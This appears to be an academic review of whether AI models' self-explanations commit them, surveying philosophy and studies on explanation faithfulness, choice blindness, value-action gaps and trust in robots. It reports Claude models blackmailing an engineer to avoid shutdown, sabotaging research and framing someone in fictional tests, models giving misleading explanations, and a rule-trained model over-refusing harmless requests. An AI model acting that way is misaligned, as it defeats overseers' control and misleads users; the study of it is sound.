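Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that people should ask automated systems for reasons. Asking for a reason means treating the other party as a rational being like oneself, so she argues that asking a program for one is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on you. Yet people often want reasons. Someone told that she was denied a mortgage because of her short loan history may wonder why loan history counts. It may show who borrows responsibly, or only who is well off, which would be less fair. The bank may have a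 reason that the system applies on its behalf, but banks often keep such reasons secret.

Taylor therefore recommends judging these systems by their outcomes, for instance by whether they consistently favour the rich. Such a check would probably expose the parole model, because an auditor with all 100 ratings could see that they follow ethnicity. It would help a prisoner less if he had seen only his own rating. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve all the purposes explanations were meant to serve.

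In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) raises a related doubt based on research on language. Researchers who test language systems usually treat a correct answer as a sign of an inner ability to understand. In ordinary life, an answer also signals that the speaker will stand by it. Someone turned down by a computer wants to know why, and who takes responsibility if the reasons are bad. Schlangen thinks a program may be able to produce justifications when challenged, but strongly doubts that commitment can ever be separated from human involvement.

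Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a reason. Graff may be right that a list of influential factors is not a reason explanation, and Baum and colleagues may still be right that Herbert needs the list. Whether the system is committed to anything is partly a separate question. A person can be committed to a reason that did not cause her action, so finding the real cause inside a machine would not show that the machine was committed to anything. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods of looking inside language models for beliefs or intentions are too fragile in any case, and that researchers should start from behaviour. For stated reasons, that means looking at what the system does after it gives one.

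### When the same system decides and explains

Peters wrote about pairs of programs, one that decides and one that explains. A large language model can do both. It produces text piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text before it. If the recruiter asks it to assess A and explain the result, the same network writes the verdict and the reason. The reason is then a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action.

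Sarkar (2024) argues that self-explanations are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. If so, they may be less accurate than LIME's explanations, which come from testing how the black box responds to changes in its input. But Peters argued that people's reasons matter even when they are inaccurate, because people act on them afterwards. Peters's case against machines therefore depends on whether a language model's reasons can affect what it does next. The table sets out his argument step by step.

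| Step in Peters's argument | A black box with a separate explainer | A language model that explains itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate program writes the explanation | True | False |
| The explanation cannot affect later decisions | True | False within a conversation; otherwise it depends on what people store or use for training |
| If it could, the decision-maker would become less accurate or redundant | Plausible | Much weaker |
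| A false explanation therefore stays false unless people step in | Follows | Does not follow |
| People who expect the system to keep to its reasons may trust it too much | Survives | Survives, if the system does not keep to them |

The second step fails because these models take the conversation so far, known as the context, as input for what they write next. If the model has written that it rejected A for lack of experience, and the recruiter then asks about B in the same conversation, that explanation is part of the input for its answer about B. A model can also write out its reasons before it reaches a verdict, so that they can influence the decision they explain. LIME can't do this, because it can only explain a decision that has already been made.

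The worry about accuracy is weaker because the explanation is an extra input and doesn't replace the network. The model can consider its earlier remark about experience along with everything else in B's application. It could still apply "no experience" too rigidly and reject applicant C despite her outstanding portfolio. People run the same risk, and courts deal with it by distinguishing cases. A language model can also distinguish cases, but perhaps so easily that its earlier reasons never constrain it.

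This shows only that nothing in a model's design prevents it from keeping to its reasons, not that it does keep to them. Even a model that did might not be regulating itself, because it might follow another program's explanation just as closely if someone pasted it into the conversation. To find out, researchers would have to compare the effect of a model's own reason with that of the same words from another source, much as an experiment on people needs a group who read somebody else's explanation.

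An explanation also influences the model's output only while it is in the context. A firm may use the same model to assess A and B in separate conversations at the same time, and B's conversation does not include the reason A received. A human recruiter who saw both applicants would probably remember that reason, but someone has to supply the model with a record, for example by storing its earlier reasons and adding them to each new conversation. The firm may also replace the model with a newer one, and A would then have trouble saying whether the reason came from the conversation, the model or the firm.

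Training can make a reason affect decisions beyond the conversation in which it was given. Developers can train a model on text that includes its explanations, and reward it when later decisions fit them. This changes the weights, so the effect can show up in every conversation. Peters allowed for this possibility by writing that explainers "currently" cannot adjust the systems they explain. The developers, not the model, would choose which reasons to reinforce, but a tendency to keep one's word can be genuine even if other people instilled it. Parents also give children reasons and expect the children to live up to them, and McGeer thinks people learn to regulate themselves through that sort of pressure.

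### Four conditions for any speaker

The theories of human reason-giving do not specify what a speaker must be made of, but they imply four conditions that any speaker's reasons must meet to function as people's reasons do. The reasons must influence later decisions, persist from one occasion to the next, be open to challenge and correction, and leave someone answerable when they fail. A particular reason can fail to meet a condition and still commit the person who gave it, as Jones's remark about the papers would if she forgot it. But if the reasons given by some kind of speaker usually failed to meet the conditions, hearers would have little basis for treating them as commitments.

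A reason influences a decision if the decision would have been different, or at least less likely, without it. A decision can agree with the stated reason without being influenced by it, since the recruiter may have valued experience all along. Influence is also not enough for commitment. Suppose the firm replaces its black box with a simple scorecard that awards points for experience, as Rudin might advise. The stated reason is now the rule, and it will govern B's application more strictly than any human promise. But if a misprint changed the points, people would complain to the firm rather than resent the scorecard.

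How long a reason must last depends on what hearers will use it for. Jones's colleague needs her rule to last until the papers arrive, and job applicants need the recruiter's reasons to last through a round of hiring. They also need to know that they are dealing with the same speaker. A language model can meet this condition in a long conversation and fail it in the next one, unless the firm keeps a record that the model uses.

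If the recruiter rejects A for lack of experience and hires B, who also lacks it, A should be able to point this out. The recruiter can then change her decision, withdraw the reason or explain how B is different. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies this part of Brandom's theory to a short answer from Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. A cannot raise his objection with LIME, though he can write to the firm. A language model will respond at once, but a quick concession proves little, because a model that concedes to good and bad objections alike is not open to correction.

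Someone must also stand to lose something when a reason fails. Jones risks her colleague's good opinion, and he can complain to her because she gave him the reason. But the person who gives a reason need not be the one who answers for it. When a press officer explains why a company closed a factory, the company has to live up to the explanation, and people may hold it to that long after she has left. A firm could answer for its software in the same way, as Herbert answers for the decision about April, and the explanation would then commit the firm rather than the software.

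The other possibility is to build a machine that can answer for itself. Dorsch (2025) considers a social robot that learns to represent psychological states, including its own, and adjusts its behaviour as a society's norms change. He thinks such a robot might regulate itself by norms as people do and meet criteria for moral and legal personhood. He urges caution, however, because people would then have to look after the robot's welfare, which would take care and attention away from the humans, animals and environment that already need them. His argument assumes that a machine able to know and govern itself would also have a welfare to protect. But a robot could perhaps know itself and keep to its stated reasons without anything going well or badly for it. Blaming it would then be hard to distinguish from adjusting it, and a person with a complaint would still need to find the people who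 run it.

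## Tests on language models: do stated reasons predict and change later behaviour?

A language model's stated reasons could affect what it does next, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do. Most researchers have tested an easier question, which is whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict its answers to other questions. An accurate explanation can do that without changing the model's behaviour. Fewer experiments have checked whether stating a reason changes what the model does afterwards.

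### Predicting a model from its explanation

Suppose a language model rejects applicant A and explains that he has no experience. A reader of that explanation then sees a copy of his application with two years of experience added, and guesses what the model will decide. If the explanation was good, she should guess better than someone who saw only the rejection. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability, because the reader has to simulate the model's answer to a changed case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defined it for language models. Its definition requires that an explanation reveal how the model handles inputs the reader has not seen, and that the reader's inferences from it be correct.

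Researchers mostly use this test to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names the factors that produced the output. They cannot look up those factors directly in a large model, but a reader who knows them should be able to predict how changing one would affect the output.

Readers often guess correctly without any explanation, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, count only the improvement. They call their measure normalized simulatability gain:

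gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If readers get 80 answers out of 100 right without the explanation and 86 with it, the explanation removed 6 of their 20 errors, so the gain is 0.3. A gain of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled them.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave her job. Both questions in a pair came from the same dataset and usually described similar people, who differed in at most one or two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, tried to predict each model's answer to the second question. Seeing the model's explanation of its first answer improved their predictions for all 18 models, and removed between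 11% and 37% of their errors.

Explanations helped on average, but between about 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. Explanations removed 43% of errors on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where people would probably most want to know a model's reasons. Some errors were unavoidable because a model does not always answer the same question in the same way. But Mayne and colleagues estimated that a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answers could have removed 78% of the errors, while the model's explanations removed only 36%.

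Human readers seem to benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 15 more correct answers in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may have come from participants looking at the same question a second time. But readers whose confidence rises much more than their accuracy are worse placed to decide when to rely on the model. GPT-4 is several generations old, so explanations from newer models may be more useful.

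It can matter whether a model gives its reasons before or after the answer. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation, using 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages and GPT-5 mini as the reader. In the first kind, the model justified its answer after giving it, and in the second, it reasoned step by step before answering. For the third, a separate program altered parts of the passage, much as LIME does, to find the sentence that most influenced the answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the reader's accuracy.

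| Model | Justification after the answer | Reasoning before the answer | Sentence found by a separate program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 24.0 | 16.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8 | 18.4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 22.3 | 14.7 |

For these small models, an outside program explained the answers better than the models did after the fact. Reasoning written beforehand did best, as expected if it helps produce the answer. But much of its value came from information about the passage: the reader's accuracy still rose by 18 points when Hong and Roth gave it Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other models' answers. Their earlier study, which also used language models as readers, found no clear advantage for step-by-step reasoning, so the difference in the table may depend on the task.

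Models' answers to questions from tidy datasets may also be easier to explain than their behaviour in ordinary use. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 said in 26 of 30 attempts that a piece of code produces numbers from 2 to 9, when it produces numbers from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake once in 30 attempts.

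Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. They also gave it three tools for reading the model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For now, someone who distrusts a model's stated reasons cannot count on these tools to find better ones.

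### Whose explanation is it?

A model's explanation might help readers even if the model has no special knowledge of why it gave its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of readers' errors, only 2 to 4 percentage points more than the substitutes did, so any capable model could have supplied most of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues still take the difference as evidence of some self-knowledge, because it appeared in all five model families.

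Karvonen and colleagues found that two small models had no advantage in predicting themselves. They trained each model to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour, and also trained it on the same data about the other model. Each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. This resembles Buckner's view that people have to infer their own reasons much as an outsider would.

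Another approach is to infer from many choices which factors a model favours, then ask the model which factor mattered most. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in 61% of cases, the factor a model named matched the one that apparently drove its choice. Some mismatches occurred when several factors had similar influence, but others occurred when one factor clearly dominated.

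*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter version of this test. Researchers drew random weights for five attributes and trained a model on 5,000 choices that followed those weights, without showing it the weights. Because the weights were random, the model could not guess them from what people usually prefer. When the researchers later asked how heavily it weighed each attribute, its answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights its choices revealed, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the training may also have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which it then retrieved, so an accurate answer does not prove that it can observe how it decides.

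This kind of measure also allows a comparison with people, which Peters found missing in 2022. According to *Self-Interpretability* (2025), the highest correlation observed between the weights people report and the weights they use is about 0.80, and models trained to report their weights reach a similar level. This is not quite the comparison Peters needed, because the human figure is the best result from separate research and the models needed special training to match it. The measure also concerns how well speakers describe their choices, whereas Peters argued that people change their later choices to fit what they have said.

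The prediction tests have the same limitation. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, models answered each question separately, so the explanation of one answer was not part of the input for the next. The explanation could help readers predict the next answer but could not influence it, so a model could score perfectly without being committed to anything it had written.

### What a stated reason changes in the same conversation

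Asking for an explanation can change a model's answers, sometimes for the worse. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which asking for explanations made models less accurate. This effect does not show that a model acts on the particular reason it gives. A better test is to have the model take a position and then check whether its answers shift towards it.

In *Kernels of selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered studies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. They had it write an essay for or against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and then measured its attitude towards him. Its attitude changed much as a person's would. The change was much larger when the researchers appeared to let it choose which essay to write.

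Choice has this effect on people too, and psychologists often explain it by cognitive dissonance. People who choose to write an essay praising a politician can't explain it by pointing to instructions, as they could if they had been required to write it, so they may conclude that they like him.

GPT-4o's behaviour may have a simpler explanation. The essay is part of the text from which the model computes what comes next, and a page of praise makes further praise more likely, whether or not the model treats the essay as its own. The effect of choice is harder to explain this way, but a model that appears to choose its side may write a more wholehearted essay. It has also learnt from human writing, in which people who choose a side usually go on to defend it. Researchers could test the simpler explanation by showing the model the same essay as somebody else's work and checking whether its attitude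 shifts as much. Lehr and colleagues leave open how closely the model's behaviour reflects the way human attitudes change.

Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) presented the result as a sign that AI can rival humans in irrationality. On the normative view, this tendency is partly useful, because a speaker who moves towards what she has said becomes easier to rely on. But the researchers, not GPT-4o, decided that there would be an essay about Putin. Consistency does not show that the position was the speaker's own, as with the Swedish participants who defended answers they had never given.

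Researchers have also tried the choice blindness trick on models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, first repeated it with 50 people, who chose the better response from pairs written by AI. On some trials, Wu then presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. They detected only 9% of the 200 swaps.

Wu then gave fifteen language models a similar task. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu replied as though it had chosen the other response, and calmly asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false report in no more than 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 called a response unhelpful and repetitive, then later praised it as focused, clear and relevant. Most of the models did far better than the people, but their task was easier because their original choice was still in the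 conversation, while the human participants had no record of theirs.

In a variation on this experiment, Wu had the models state their choice without explaining it, and then made the same false report. Four of the fifteen accepted it significantly more often than when they had given reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of false reports, up from 1.5%. One model changed in the opposite direction, and six caught nearly every false report with or without reasons. Writing down a reason therefore helped keep a few of the models to their choices.

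Wu regards this as shallow text matching, not self-monitoring. That may be right, but it matters less for whether the earlier text influences later choices. A judge who rereads an earlier opinion before deciding a new case also relies on a text, and the opinion still constrains her if she follows it. The more serious limitation is that the models were only repeating a choice between the same two responses. Wu did not test whether a model that had preferred one response for its accuracy would then give accuracy more weight when choosing between two others.

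The models also gave up their choices easily. In another condition, Wu reported a model's choice correctly but openly pressed it to change its mind. Half of the thirteen models gave in at least 91% of the time. Some of these models had reliably corrected the false reports, so they evidently had access to their choices. If Jones dropped her rule about the papers whenever someone frowned at it, her colleague would soon stop planning around it. Most of the models Wu tested were small or are now old, and newer ones may hold out better. But the experiment shows why researchers should test stated reasons under pressure as well as in calm conversation.

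### Words in one conversation, deeds in another

When a model states a value in one conversation and makes a choice in another, the statement cannot directly influence the choice, but the two may still agree because the same training produced both. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared how far models agreed with 56 values to the actions they chose when those values were at stake, in scenarios set in twelve countries. For GPT-4o mini, most gaps between agreement and action were small, but they were larger for some values, including independence, moderation and choosing one's own goals.

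*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports a related test in which models faced everyday dilemmas twice, the second time with the values behind each option spelled out. Larger models generally changed their decisions less often, as did most models trained to behave as their developers intend (alignment training). In both studies the "deeds" were answers to questions about what to do, so neither study observed models carrying out tasks.

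If a model's choices match its stated values in tests like these, its statements can be used to predict its choices, but the match does not show that stating the values had any effect. Mismatches are more informative because they show what happens when nothing connects the statement to the choice.

Mayne and colleagues describe a clear case in which GPT-5.2's explanation failed to predict its later choice. Asked whether a self-driving car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women, the model chose to go straight. It explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

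A person who did this would be expected to explain why, because the principle she gave applies to both versions of the case, and the versions differ only in something she had not mentioned. GPT-5.2 had no record of what it had written about the first version when it was given the second, so it was not ignoring an earlier commitment. But someone who had relied on its explanation would have been just as badly misled.

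Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, found the same gap in rules that a model states about itself. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, how it handles requests that involve discrimination, and it answered that it would not respond to them. In another conversation, a user asked for an argument that non-Western thinkers should be ignored, and Llama complied. To measure the problem, Pres and colleagues had another model write new requests that Llama's stated rules required it to refuse. Llama refused only 36% of them.

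Memory between sessions could close some of this gap by making the test across conversations much like the test within one. These experiments did not give the models such a memory, so its effect can only be inferred. Wu's results suggest that some models might keep to an earlier choice less firmly if the record contained only "rejected A" than if it also included the reason. Memory would not make a model resist pressure, however, and it would introduce a new risk. Six of Wu's models sometimes accepted a false account of what they had chosen a moment earlier, even though the correct information was still visible to them. They might accept a false entry in a stored record more readily, because they would have nothing to check it against.

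### Training explanations to fit conduct

If what a model says about itself does not match what it does, developers can change either one. Most research has tried to make the explanations more accurate without changing the behaviour.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added misleading hints to test questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They rewarded a model for reasoning that let a reader tell whether the hint had changed its answer. The model could still defer to the professor if its reasoning made that clear. Readers became about 35 points better at detecting a hint's influence, but only 2 points better at predicting answers to a wider range of changed questions. The improvement also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer, so the model had mostly learnt to report one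 kind of influence.

Pres and colleagues tried explanation training in a setting where they knew the right answer. They taught a model to imitate 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For half of the coins, the model could produce realistic sequences of flips but could not state the chance of heads. They then rewarded it for stating chances that fitted its own flips. Its statements improved, even for ten coins left out of this training. On those ten, it did almost as well as a model that had learnt the true chances for all the other coins. A model can therefore learn to describe its own tendencies from examples of its behaviour.

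Training models to explain messier behaviour is harder. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a certain edit would have changed their response. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt that were not used in training. But when the researchers trained them to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weak readers and misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

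When a model's words and conduct disagree, all of this training corrects the words, as Anscombe's detective would correct his list of what a shopper bought. A commitment requires correcting the conduct to match the words, and developers have tried that too.

### Training conduct to fit the developer's reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct serious misbehaviour in its Claude models. In tests using fictional scenarios, some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, which did such things in 22% of their tests.

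Researchers first trained a language model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation similar to the one in the test. This reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. They then produced new examples using instructions that encouraged the AI to think about ethics and be open about its reasons, and removed those instructions before training. The AI also behaved properly in these examples, but it explained why more often. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

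This comparison comes closest, among these studies, to an experiment on reasons themselves, since the AI resisted the temptation in both sets of examples. The temporary instructions may have improved the responses in other ways, though, so the reasons may not account for the whole difference. But a later result supports the same conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. This worked as well as training on a set of direct examples 28 times as large, and led to better behaviour in a broader audit. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised its advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

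People also face pressure to follow the advice they give, and may look like hypocrites if they don't. The resemblance to Claude is limited, because nobody reminded Claude of its advice during the tests or complained when it acted differently. Training had changed the model's weights, and with them its general tendencies, before the tests began.

The principles came from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. In further experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The best combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The models did not fully take on the character in the documents. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this difference persisted in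 the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Reasons can also affect what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their developer's principles before training them on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described. Similarly, in Horty's model, the same decision affects later cases differently depending on the reason given for it.

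It is still uncertain how widely such training works. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on dilemmas much like those in the test, it did better on the test but not in the broader audit. They think this kind of training is likely to fix the symptom but not the underlying problem. Training on advice carried over further, but they tested it in a limited set of fictional situations and say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

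The developer chose the reasons in all this work. A user who knows Claude's constitution may have good grounds to expect certain conduct and to complain to Anthropic if Claude behaves otherwise. But Claude did not create that expectation by explaining itself to the user. Claude is more like an employee who has absorbed her firm's code of conduct than like Jones, who made up a rule in the corridor and then had to keep it.

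### Training conduct to fit the model's own rules

Pres and colleagues came closer to Jones's case. They asked Llama to state its rule for a category of requests, and separately collected its responses to such requests. Several copies of the same model, each following a different ethical theory, then judged whether each response complied with the rule. The researchers used these judgments as rewards in three versions of the training, which changed the rules to fit the responses, the responses to fit the rules, or both.

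The table shows results on three tests. The first is Mayne and colleagues' measure of how much a rule helps another model predict Llama's responses. The second is how often Llama refused new requests that it should have refused under its rule. The third is how often it complied with a standard set of harmful requests.

| What the training changed | Gain from reading the rule | Refused when the rule required it | Gave in to harmful requests |
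| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| The rules | 0.81 | 92% | Less often, but with the smallest drop |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| The responses | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

Changing the responses made Llama much safer, but it also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The copies of Llama judged that its responses now fitted its rules better, even for two categories of request that the training had left out. But the rules became a worse guide for another model, which predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately after reading a rule than without it. Pres and colleagues explain that the rules had stayed vague, so different models could disagree about what they required. A rule can hardly commit a speaker to anything if listeners cannot tell whether she has broken it.

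Without safeguards, the models tended to settle on a vague principle, such as "be safe", for every situation. Like a recruiter's "wasn't the right fit", such a principle is easy to satisfy and gives a user almost no information. To discourage vagueness, the researchers had to ask for specific conditions and add other rewards.

It is also unclear how much the stated rules contributed. Pres and colleagues trained another copy of Llama by rewarding good responses without using any stated rules. On the second test in the table, this copy did slightly better than the one trained to follow its stated rules. Llama may already have applied much the same standards when it judged responses without the rules, in which case writing them down added little.

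To test whether a rule affects a model's behaviour because the model stated it, researchers could randomly vary the rule, as the card trick varies what people defend. They could lead some copies of a model to state a strict rule and others a lenient one, train each copy to follow the rule it stated, and see whether the copies behave differently on new requests. Even if they did, the developers would have compared the model's words with its conduct and corrected the difference, whereas Jones can make up a rule and keep it the next day without anyone's help.

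## AI explanations in use: how users, firms and courts treat them

Applicant A will never see tests like these. He gets one decision from the firm's software, perhaps with a sentence explaining it, and has to choose whether to accept it. The recruiter sees many more of its decisions, but she usually has to act on the software's advice before anyone knows whether it was good. Psychologists have studied how explanations affect people in her position. Courts and legislators have begun to settle what people in A's position may ask for, and from whom.

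### Following advice because it comes with an explanation

Ideally, an explanation would make users follow an AI system's advice more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system advised them using photographs and technical details, and its advice was right for three-quarters of the cars. Some participants also read an explanation of the advice, and some saw the system's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details.

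Both additions led people to follow correct advice more often, but neither helped them reject wrong advice, and the separate verdicts made them worse at it. When participants could see that the two verdicts agreed, they rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the verdicts were hidden. They apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

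People who read explanations still made better decisions overall, simply because the advice was usually right. The group that saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts judged 66.9% of the cars correctly, compared with 61.8% for the group that saw only the advice. Agreeing with the system every time would have scored 75%.

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model helped people use correct advice and recover from wrong advice on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

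| Experiment | What the researchers added to the advice | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used cars | An explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% (not significant) |
| Used cars | Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| LSAT questions | An explanation by a language model | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

The difference may lie in what readers can check. Someone who reads an argument about an LSAT question can look for a faulty step because she has the question in front of her. Mishra and colleagues point out that their explanations described how the system had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. Applicant A's case falls between these two. If the software's reason is "no experience", he can check whether that is true of him, but not whether it deserved so much weight.

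People may trust an AI system less after it misleads them, yet still often be persuaded by it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5. For each student, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The student learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had been unsure about. It persuaded over 95% of the students it had always advised correctly and 61% of those it had misled all four times.

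The students had at least become more cautious. Without feedback, a model's bad record did not have this effect. Across the four experiments, people who learned the correct answers accepted an always-right model's answer 67% of the time and an always-wrong model's 21% of the time, while people who got no feedback did so 38% and 48% of the time. The recruiter usually gets no feedback, since she never finds out how the people she rejected would have done in the job.

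Jones and colleagues also asked the students why their adviser had been wrong. Those with the always-wrong model thought mistakes were about as likely as the true explanation, which was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. This distinction matters a great deal between people, because an honest mistake can excuse someone in a way that deliberate deception cannot. Users who cannot tell the two apart may notice that a system is unreliable without knowing whether anyone is to blame.

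### Robots that explain, apologise and promise

Webb, Huang and colleagues studied what happens after a robot refuses to help someone (*When Robots Say No*, 2025). They had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate, which refused each player's call for help halfway through. Half of the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. In both versions, the robot came back after 30 seconds and the rest of the game was the same.

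Players repeatedly rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10. Trust fell immediately after the refusal, whether or not the robot gave a reason. The average dropped from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who got no reason, and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who got one. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.89 among players given the reason, but only to 6.21 among the others. The reason therefore helped gradually, as players saw the robot behave like a teammate again. Some of the difference may come from tone, since the refusal without a reason, "I'm busy", was a curt reply to players in a burning building.

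The kind of reason matters too. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students follow a virtual guide on two simulated military missions. The guide, a human for half the students and a robot for the other half, was supposed to steer them away from explosives, but on each mission one went off just ahead of them. The guide explained on one mission that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and on the other that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The table shows the students' ratings on a five-point scale before and after each explanation.

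| What students rated | "My sensor was too weak" | "We were losing time" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | 2.4 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Goodwill towards the student | 3.1 → 3.8 | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0 → 3.8 | 3.1 → 3.2 |

Blaming the weak sensor is close to an excuse, while citing the need for speed is a justification. The excuse worked better, as it did in experiments on explanations between people. Every student heard an explanation on both missions, so some of the recovery may have come from time passing, but that cannot account for the fall in goodwill after the justification. Goodwill fell because the students had learned that their guide would risk their safety to save time.

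The ratings of ability are harder to explain if listeners use reasons only to predict what will happen. A student who hears that the sensor is weak has good reason to expect it to miss the next explosive, yet students rated the guide as more capable than they had just after the blast. Kox and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that admitting the failure made the guide seem aware of its own limits, and that some students blamed the sensor rather than the guide. Students also distinguished the robot from its sensor, even though the sensor was part of the robot. The researchers found no difference in how trust in the human and the robot developed, but both were game characters controlled by an experimenter in the next room.

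People also seem to prefer chatbots to explain their mistakes. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies, and found that users generally preferred the explanatory ones. Users agreed less about the right apology when a chatbot had made something up. Each user saw only one mistake and one scripted apology, so their preferences reflect how the apology sounded, not whether anything improved afterwards.

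Trust is much harder to repair after repeated errors. The University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment where 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. By the third mistake, none of these fully restored trust. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) studied a robot whose words and gestures repeatedly failed to match. People lost more trust in the robot if it failed again after promising to do better than if it had only apologised. Participants in Schweitzer and colleagues' money game reacted similarly to a human partner's broken promises.

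### Do users expect the system to act on its reason?

None of these researchers asked users whether they expected the system to apply its stated reason later. The experiment on broken promises comes closest, but a promise is an explicit statement of what the robot will do. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, in which researchers summarise their own work, suggests that explanations may help users adjust their expectations of later interactions. In the underlying experiment, people gave ChatGPT's numerical estimates more weight when they came with an explanation, and less when the explanation gave people reason to think the estimate was poor. The researchers measured how people used the advice but did not measure what they expected of the system next time.

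The firefighting game could supply the missing test of whether players treat a robot's reason as a commitment. Suppose the robot refuses to help a player, explaining that it must first get someone out of the building. Later the player calls again while another person is visibly trapped, and the robot abandons that person to help her. A player who only wants a helpful robot should be pleased, but one who took its reason as a commitment should think less of it, even though she benefits from the inconsistency. The researchers could then ask whether she expects the robot to act differently next time, or holds it or the company that built it accountable.

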